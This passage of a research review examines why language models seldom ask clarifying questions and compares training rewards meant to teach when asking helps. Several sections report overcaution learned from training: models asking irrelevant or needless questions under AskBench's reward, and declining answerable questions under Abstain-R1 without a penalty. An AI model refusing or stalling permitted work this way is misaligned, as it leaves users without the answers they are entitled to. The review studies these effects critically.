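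The other datasets are inconclusive. On LMArena, answering immediately and asking first both have small negative changes, so neither can be a clean measure of asking. The +31 on Reddit is for a feature that combines directness with brevity, and comments without follow-up questions did worse there. Asking for clarification helped in Tülu 3, where language models supplied the labels. Community Alignment has no feature about clarifying questions, so we can learn little about them from its labels.

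These figures are all correlations, and they don't separate ambiguous requests from clear ones. A rater is right to reject a needless question about a clear request, and a reward model should learn that preference. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively right answers, which would exclude many ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Annie?"

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger difference in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by a language model. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count included all questions, even rhetorical ones and offers of further help. The paper also gives 18.4% as the figure for the whole dataset, so one of its two descriptions of that number is probably wrong.

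### How a judge scores clarifying questions

In a more direct test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge score replies to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out as written. Replies that answered several readings of the prompt averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

They also looked at WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores responses to real users' prompts. Among the 50 prompts that their reward model predicted would divide people most, they found eight that were underspecified. One of the models asked for clarification in six of those eight cases, and the model that asked lost in five of the six.

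Six cases are too few to establish much. The CocoNot result is stronger evidence, but it compares asking a question with answering several readings of the request, and answering several can be better when each needs only a short answer. The result doesn't show that the judge would prefer a single guess to a question. The judge's preference still matters for training wherever a judge provides the reward.

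None of the studies described here ran the equivalent test on a reward model, though it would be fairly easy. For each of several hundred ambiguous requests, researchers would write a guess, a guess with its assumption stated, an answer covering every reading and a clarifying question. A good reward model should score the question higher, relative to the guess, as the readings become more evenly likely. If the question always scored lower, the reward model would be penalising questions even when the user needed one. This is plausible because reward models give low scores to hedged answers, but a question, unlike a hedge, lets the user resolve the doubt.

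### An experiment with preference training

Shaikh and colleagues tested the effect of training itself. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support chats, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then sorted the messages by type: clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more information about something already understood; and acknowledgements such as "I see".

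In the emotional support chats, 3.1% of people's messages were clarifying questions, compared with none of GPT-3.5's. In the English lessons the figures were 3.8% and 0.6%.

To look for the cause, Shaikh and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers did this with Mistral 7B and then trained it with DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs. They also tested versions of Llama 7B that another team had trained on human preference data, including HH-RLHF. The table gives the results for the emotional support chats, with agreement shown as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100.

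| Writer of the messages | Clarifying questions | Agreement on when to clarify | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 48 | 27.9% |
| Llama 7B, pretrained only | 3.01% | 14.5 | 15.6% |
| Llama 7B after fine-tuning | 2.24% | 14.4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 7B after fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11% | 5.2 | 11.2% |
| Llama 7B after fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58% | 6.5 | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning | 0.47% | 12.4 | 20.0% |
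| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning and DPO | 0.93% | 9.8 | 16.0% |

Follow-up questions fell by a fifth to a quarter in all three comparisons, which fits the researchers' conclusion that preference training reduced these types of message regardless of the model or algorithm. But clarifying questions became slightly rarer only with DPO on Llama, and became more common with PPO and on Mistral. For PPO, the researchers report an average fall of 7% across the three types, which includes a 15% rise in clarifying questions.

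These changes in clarifying questions are also tiny. The 100 chats contain at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so the rise on Mistral is about five messages.

The evidence on when models ask supports the hypothesis more. Llama's agreement with people on when to clarify fell by more than half after preference training. Mistral's agreement tended to fall as DPO continued, with a correlation of −0.78 across ten checkpoints. But all ten came from one training run, and the 95% intervals around Mistral's two agreement figures are wider than the figures themselves. The human benchmark of 48 is also shaky because it comes from comparing two therapists who wrote only four clarifying questions between them.

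The fall in follow-up questions may be the more relevant result, because some of these questions are about a detail that the answer depends on. In one chat, a person said they had no close friends because they didn't trust people, and the supporter asked whether that meant family or people in general. The paper counts this question as a follow-up, but useful advice would depend on the person's reply.

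The experiment varied the training and kept the conversations the same, so it is better evidence of cause than the win-rate figures. It applies to 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 playing a supporter, a role that involves asking questions. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models and ambiguous requests to show that preference training explains the low asking rates reported in 2026.

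### Other reasons a model may not ask

Models may learn to answer directly from the example responses they imitate before preference training begins. Shaikh and colleagues found that only 11.8% of samples from UltraChat, their fine-tuning dataset, contained a question of any kind. Llama's use of clarifying questions fell most during this fine-tuning, from 3.01% to 2.24%. But further fine-tuning of Mistral had no clear effect on its agreement with people, so the evidence for this explanation is also mixed.

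OpenAI's older models show a similar pattern, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about how their training differed to identify the cause. GPT-3.5 Instruct, which Shaikh and colleagues describe as trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29% of messages, about as often as people did. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. All three models almost never asked clarifying questions.

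Training with automatically checked answers could also discourage clarifying questions, even without human raters. A program that compares a reply with a known answer will normally give a clarifying question no credit, even if the request was ambiguous. If most training prompts are fully specified mathematics or coding problems, a model may learn to always attempt an answer. This follows from how such rewards work, but the studies above didn't test it.

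Benchmarks can create the same incentive, because developers use them to decide which version of a model to release. Dutta and colleagues say their own count of conversational errors would have favoured making assumptions over asking if they hadn't set a lower penalty for irrelevant questions early in a conversation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks scored by LLM judges leave out prompts that divide people, so that a model with a consistent policy of asking doesn't lose points for it. Without those prompts, though, the benchmarks wouldn't measure whether a model handles ambiguity well.

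Instructions also have a large effect. Qwen3.5 27B asked far more often when given permission, so its earlier training hadn't removed the ability to ask. But preference training might still have made answering the default, which the instruction then overrode. A model may also answer because it hasn't noticed that the request has a second reading, and neither a different label nor permission to ask would directly fix that.

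Some models ask too many questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports that on AmbigQA, a prompted model overused both clarifying questions and answers covering several readings, which would be unexpected if models were generally reluctant to ask. GPT-5.2 also asked many unnecessary questions in long tasks, but OpenAI may have trained it specifically to use tools for asking, so its behaviour there may reveal little about ordinary chat.

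Shaikh and colleagues saw the same problem when they told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary and not to overdo it. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the 28% for people. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their timing agreed with people's slightly less than chance would predict. A preference against questions could explain why the model rarely asked by default, but not why it asked at the wrong moments when told to ask.

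## How can models be trained to ask when it helps?

Developers can avoid the limits of single-turn labels by scoring a clarifying question only after the conversation has continued, or by designing a reward function that directly favours useful questions. Researchers have tried both, mostly on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and with another language model simulating the user.

### Scoring a question by where it leads

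Zhang, Knox and Choi designed double-turn labels for factual questions with several accepted answers, such as "Who played Annie?" Their procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. The researchers create one simulated user for each accepted answer, so Annie gets three, one per film.
3. Every simulated user replies to every clarifying question.
4. Another model reads each exchange and gives that user a final answer.
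5. Each of the seven first replies is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three users each have a different film in mind, from 1982, 1999 or 2014. The direct answer, Aileen Quinn, who starred in the 1982 film, satisfies one of them. Asking "Which film do you mean?" satisfies two if the answering model knows the stars of the 1982 and 2014 films but not the 1999 one. All three users give the same reply to "Do you mean a film or the stage musical?", so the model answers Aileen Quinn each time. That question also satisfies only one user, and the direct answer wins the tie. DPO then trains the model on the resulting preference pairs.

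This score avoids the majority-vote problem from the egg example, but it is biased towards asking. Each accepted answer counts as one user, so a reading that hardly anyone intends counts as much as the obvious one. A question also wins if it satisfies even slightly more users than a direct answer, which amounts to setting k, the penalty for asking, close to zero.

The researchers tested the method on AmbigQA. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how well the answers given to the different users match the answers they wanted.

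| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, imitating examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

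The version that uses double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than the one that uses the single-turn reward model, which the paper summarises as 4–5%. Both versions always ask, and both learned from comparisons between the same clarifying questions, so the gain shows that looking ahead helps to pick better questions. It doesn't show that single-turn labels make models answer when they should ask, because the single-turn comparisons didn't include direct answers.

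Some of the benefit of asking may also come from hints in the simulated user's replies. With Llama 2, always asking raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there is nothing to clarify. The researchers conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even then. But GPT-4, which played the user, had been given the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but other clues could remain.

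The models that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% to 61% of the time. The paper reports a 3% improvement over existing methods in deciding when to ask. Its measure credits a direct answer only if the question is unambiguous and the answer would be right. By that measure, the Llama 2 version decided correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a model that asked equally often but at random. The Llama 2 version's decisions matched people's labels of which questions are ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more often than random asking (52.1%) and less often than a separate model trained to make the decision (59.0%).

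In most of these tests, one model asked the question and another gave the final answer. Merging the two into a single model, which is closer to how a chatbot works, lowered F1 by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

### Paying for questions with explicit rewards

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, where the reward can depend on what a question asks about or what the user's reply adds.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench and a reward to go with it. They had a language model remove or blur some details in exam questions and list what was missing. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and gives his ECG findings. The shortened version is "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" An LLM judge checks each reply against the list of missing details,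 plays the user and assigns the reward.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of the missing details | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
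| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Asking what the ECG shows adds 0.8 to the reward, while asking for the patient's address subtracts 0.8. After training, Qwen2.5 7B answered 61.5% of the incomplete questions correctly, up from 33.2%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of the conversations that reached a final answer, up from 21.4%.

The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the model also improved on complete questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. A second version, trained to correct false claims in the user's message, reached 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Training a small model to ask questions shouldn't add that much medical knowledge. Overlap between the training and test questions or lenient grading could explain the jump, and either would also inflate the AskBench scores, since a quarter of that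 benchmark comes from MedQA. Overlap is less likely to have inflated the figures for obtaining missing details.

AskBench's reward also needs a list of missing details for every training question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, avoid the list by measuring how much the user's reply helps. Their method, CIGAsk, gives each clarifying question this score:

information gain = log P(right answer, given the user's reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

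In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an operating loss carryforward from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. Suppose a model gives the right figure a probability of 0.4 before the user replies. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the reply raises this probability to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.4), or 0.81. Asking "Could you provide more context?" only gets the user to repeat the request, so the gain is about zero. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training calculates the probabilities. When the researchers let the model in training score its own questions, it asked a question for only 23% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the fixed copy scored them.

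Information gain can reward only questions that the model already asks, so CIGAsk adds a bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask.

| Request | Model asks | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If a request has probability q of being ambiguous, the average bonus is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for answering. Asking therefore has the higher average bonus whenever q is above one third. Raising the bonus for answering a clear request from zero to 0.3 would raise that threshold to one half. Li and colleagues present the zero as a way to reserve the positive bonus for useful behaviour, but it also biases the model towards asking.

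They tested each part of the reward on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables. All versions in the table are Qwen2.5 7B. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in training | F1 | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
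| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and both parts improve the answers. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences could be noise.

The full version asks about ambiguous requests more than three times as often as about clear ones, but about six in ten of its questions would probably be unnecessary, because only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests with that mix, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 that were already clear. The same method did much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so fewer than one in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

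CIGAsk may also ask too little outside the domain it was trained on. After training on PACIFIC, the Qwen model asked for clarification on only 9.4% of questions from NQ Open, a set of real Google searches. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model doesn't ask too often. But annotators for AmbigQA, which uses questions from the same source, marked about 56% of its questions as ambiguous.

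### Letting the developer set the cost

The right amount of asking depends on the setting. A driver using a voice assistant may prefer one short question to a long list of possible answers, while someone writing from a desktop may prefer the list. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* describes a model that receives these costs as numbers in its prompt. Its reward is

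reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so an α of 20 corresponds to k = 0.2 in the earlier calculation. The model can ask at most one question, and it can also answer several readings at once. A β of 5 takes 50 points off a ten-word answer, which rules out long lists.

In training, the model has many conversations with a simulated user about each request. For each pair of costs, the researchers find which type of reply earns the most on average across all the readings, then fine-tune the model on the best conversations of that type. Averaging keeps the model from learning from lucky guesses, which can earn more than a sensible question in any one conversation.

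They compared the trained model, Gemma 2 9B, with two larger models that received the costs and instructions but no special training. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification on AmbigQA questions.

| Cost of a question, α | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

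Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose, while Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer, so newer models may need less training to follow instructions about the penalty. The trained model reduced its questions the most, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training.

The model was less reliable at choosing which requests to ask about. In cases where raising α from 0 to 20 should change whether it asks, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. A developer can therefore use α to control how often this model asks, but can be less sure that the remaining questions are the most useful ones.

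### Learning when to stop asking

Some requests need more than one clarifying question, and the model has to decide after each reply whether it knows enough to answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this with a dataset of shopping conversations. A user asks a question such as "What size is that jacket?" and the model sees a list of the items the user could mean. It can name an item or ask about one attribute at a time, such as brand or price, up to a limit of three questions. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

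Before training, Qwen2.5 7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Few of the unneeded questions were requests for clarification. The model mostly offered to add items to the cart or help with something else. Its prompt told it that it was a shopping assistant but didn't instruct it to identify the item.

The researchers wrote a program that always asks the most useful next question, then fine-tuned the model to imitate it. The fine-tuned model asked questions in all the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones, and in 98% of cases it asked exactly as many questions as the program. Training raised its average reward from 0.486 to 0.938.

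Training this fine-tuned model further with two common reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, didn't improve it. With both methods, the model tended to stop asking too early when a case needed two or three questions. In one of five GRPO runs, it stopped asking second questions partway through training. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it rewards a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same conversation. Scoring each question separately by its information gain is one way to avoid this.

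Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, BACE, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. The model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small trained scorer picks one. BACE's reward was 0.940, practically the same as imitation alone. It did better on the hardest cases, asking the right number of questions and naming the right item 56.2% of the time, against 47.9% for imitation. But there are only 48 of these cases, so the difference is about four cases.

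The task is so narrow that the rule "ask while more than one item is still possible" explains nearly all of BACE's decisions. In a clear case, the list contains only one item, so a model can decide whether to ask by counting. With two items left, a guess scores 0 on average and a question followed by the right answer scores 0.9, so the model doesn't have to learn a real trade-off. Counting doesn't work in ordinary conversation, where nobody gives the model a list of what the user might mean.

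### Rewards that teach too much caution

Training can easily teach a model to ask needless questions, as AskBench's reward shows. On any turn before the last, an irrelevant question scores 1.2 points higher than a final answer, even a correct one. The published formula also rewards asking about a missing detail even if the user has since supplied it. The training questions were all incomplete or misleading, so the model had no practice with requests it should simply answer.

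Zhao and colleagues' results on IN3, a benchmark with both vague and clear tasks, fit this. Before training, Qwen answered every clear task without asking. The version trained on missing details answered 62.5% of them without asking, and the version trained to correct false claims answered 50%. These percentages probably describe only eight tasks, since every rate Zhao and colleagues report for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth.

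Larger tests on AskBench itself gave similar results. In conversations that contained a false claim, the version trained to correct such claims asked at least one unnecessary question 46.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% before training. Zhao and colleagues say developers can tune this extra caution. The obvious way would be to include clear requests in the training data and reward immediate answers to them.

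A similar problem arises when developers reward a model for declining. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions that are clear in meaning but impossible to answer, such as a request for x² + y when nothing defines y. The model should write "I don't know" and then say what is missing, which is much like asking a clarifying question, though these requests aren't ambiguous in the usual sense. Doing both correctly earns 1 point, and "I don't know" with a wrong explanation earns 0.3. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" carries a penalty, which the researchers varied.

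| Training | Correct, answerable questions | "I don't know", answerable questions | "I don't know", unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

The arithmetic explains the second row. About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. Suppose a model can't tell which ones, but can always name something that would be missing if a question were unanswerable. With no penalty for declining answerable questions, declining everything earns 0.3 on average. Attempting everything earns 0.7 times the model's accuracy on answerable questions, so declining earns more if that accuracy is below 43%. With a penalty of 1, declining everything earns −0.4, and attempting an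 answer is always better.

Similar training without unanswerable questions produced 67.5% accuracy (last row of the table), about ten points more than Liang and colleagues' final model. Much of that difference comes from answerable questions on which the final model says "I don't know". Liang and colleagues say that their model keeps its performance on answerable questions, and it does improve on the untrained version, but the model trained without unanswerable questions is the fairer comparison.

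### Asking, then answering wrongly

A model can correctly decide to ask a clarifying question and still fail the user. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two models on the PACIFIC dataset and scored the decision to ask separately from the final answer.

| Model after fine-tuning | Asks when ambiguous | Final answer correct, if it asked | Asks and answers correctly |
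|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 18% | 13% |

Before fine-tuning, both models almost never asked about the ambiguous requests. They quickly learned to ask, but over 70% of the conversations in which they asked still ended with a wrong answer. Tracking only the asking rate would therefore have overstated their improvement.

Su and Healey's figures don't establish their conclusion that models are weakest at using the user's reply, because a wrong final answer can also follow from a bad question. GPT-4o played the user and compared each question a model asked with the one in the dataset. If the two didn't match in meaning, GPT-4o replied only "irrelevant", and the tested model had to answer without the missing detail. Su and Healey acknowledge that models may ask about the wrong thing, but they don't report how often this happened. Giving the models the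 dataset's own question and reply, then asking for the final answer, would separate the two causes.

CIGAsk's average F1 of 0.768 after asking isn't comparable with the earlier result on the same dataset, though it looks much better. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, and the average includes the many clear requests about which CIGAsk asked unnecessarily. Those are easier to answer, so the average could be high even if CIGAsk does poorly on ambiguous requests.

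### Training with simulated users

None of the experiments in this section had people answer the models' questions. Simulated users make the training practical, since one run can involve many thousands of conversations. But a model trained this way learns which questions work on the simulator, whose behaviour depends partly on its instructions.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by repeating CIGAsk's training with three different ones.

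| Simulated user | F1 | Asks when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.677 | 46.2% |

The smallest simulator's replies often contradicted what the user was supposed to want. For example, when the model asked which expense the user meant, the simulator said research and development, but the right reply was selling, general and administrative expenses. When the researchers checked eight ambiguous cases by hand, the 3B simulator's reply fitted the user's intention in one case and the 7B simulator's in all eight.

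An inconsistent reply makes the right answer look less likely, so a good question can score badly on information gain. Real users also misread questions and change their minds, so the result gives some reason to worry about learning from real conversations, although people's mistakes may differ from those of a small language model.

Even an accurate user simulator can train a model to ask questions that don't suit real users. Li and colleagues told theirs to reveal only one detail at a time and to ask the model to be more specific if its question was vague. A real user asked "Could you tell me more?" might explain everything. CIGAsk's tendency to ask narrow questions may suit real users, but these instructions would have produced it even if it didn't.

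AskBench has nearly the opposite bias, because a single question that covers every missing detail scores highest. In one medical case, the missing details include the child's exact age, vital signs, gestational age at birth, geographic origin and diet, and whether there is a "positive fluid wave", which a doctor checks for by tapping the abdomen. The simulated user can supply all of this because it has the original exam question. A parent asking about a sick child would find the question long and couldn't answer parts of it.

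Simulated users also don't get bored or leave. Most of these rewards apply a fixed penalty for asking a question, or no penalty, instead of modelling the user's patience. Steerable self-play makes the penalty explicit, but someone still has to work out how large it should be for a particular group of users, which the researchers leave for future work.

Double-turn labels could come from people. Zhang, Knox and Choi describe the procedure with human annotators in mind, but used simulated ones in their experiments. With the same number of candidates as in those experiments, each person would have to answer six clarifying questions and judge seven outcomes for every request, instead of comparing two replies. Even a few hundred such labels would let researchers check whether the questions that score best with simulated users also score best with people.
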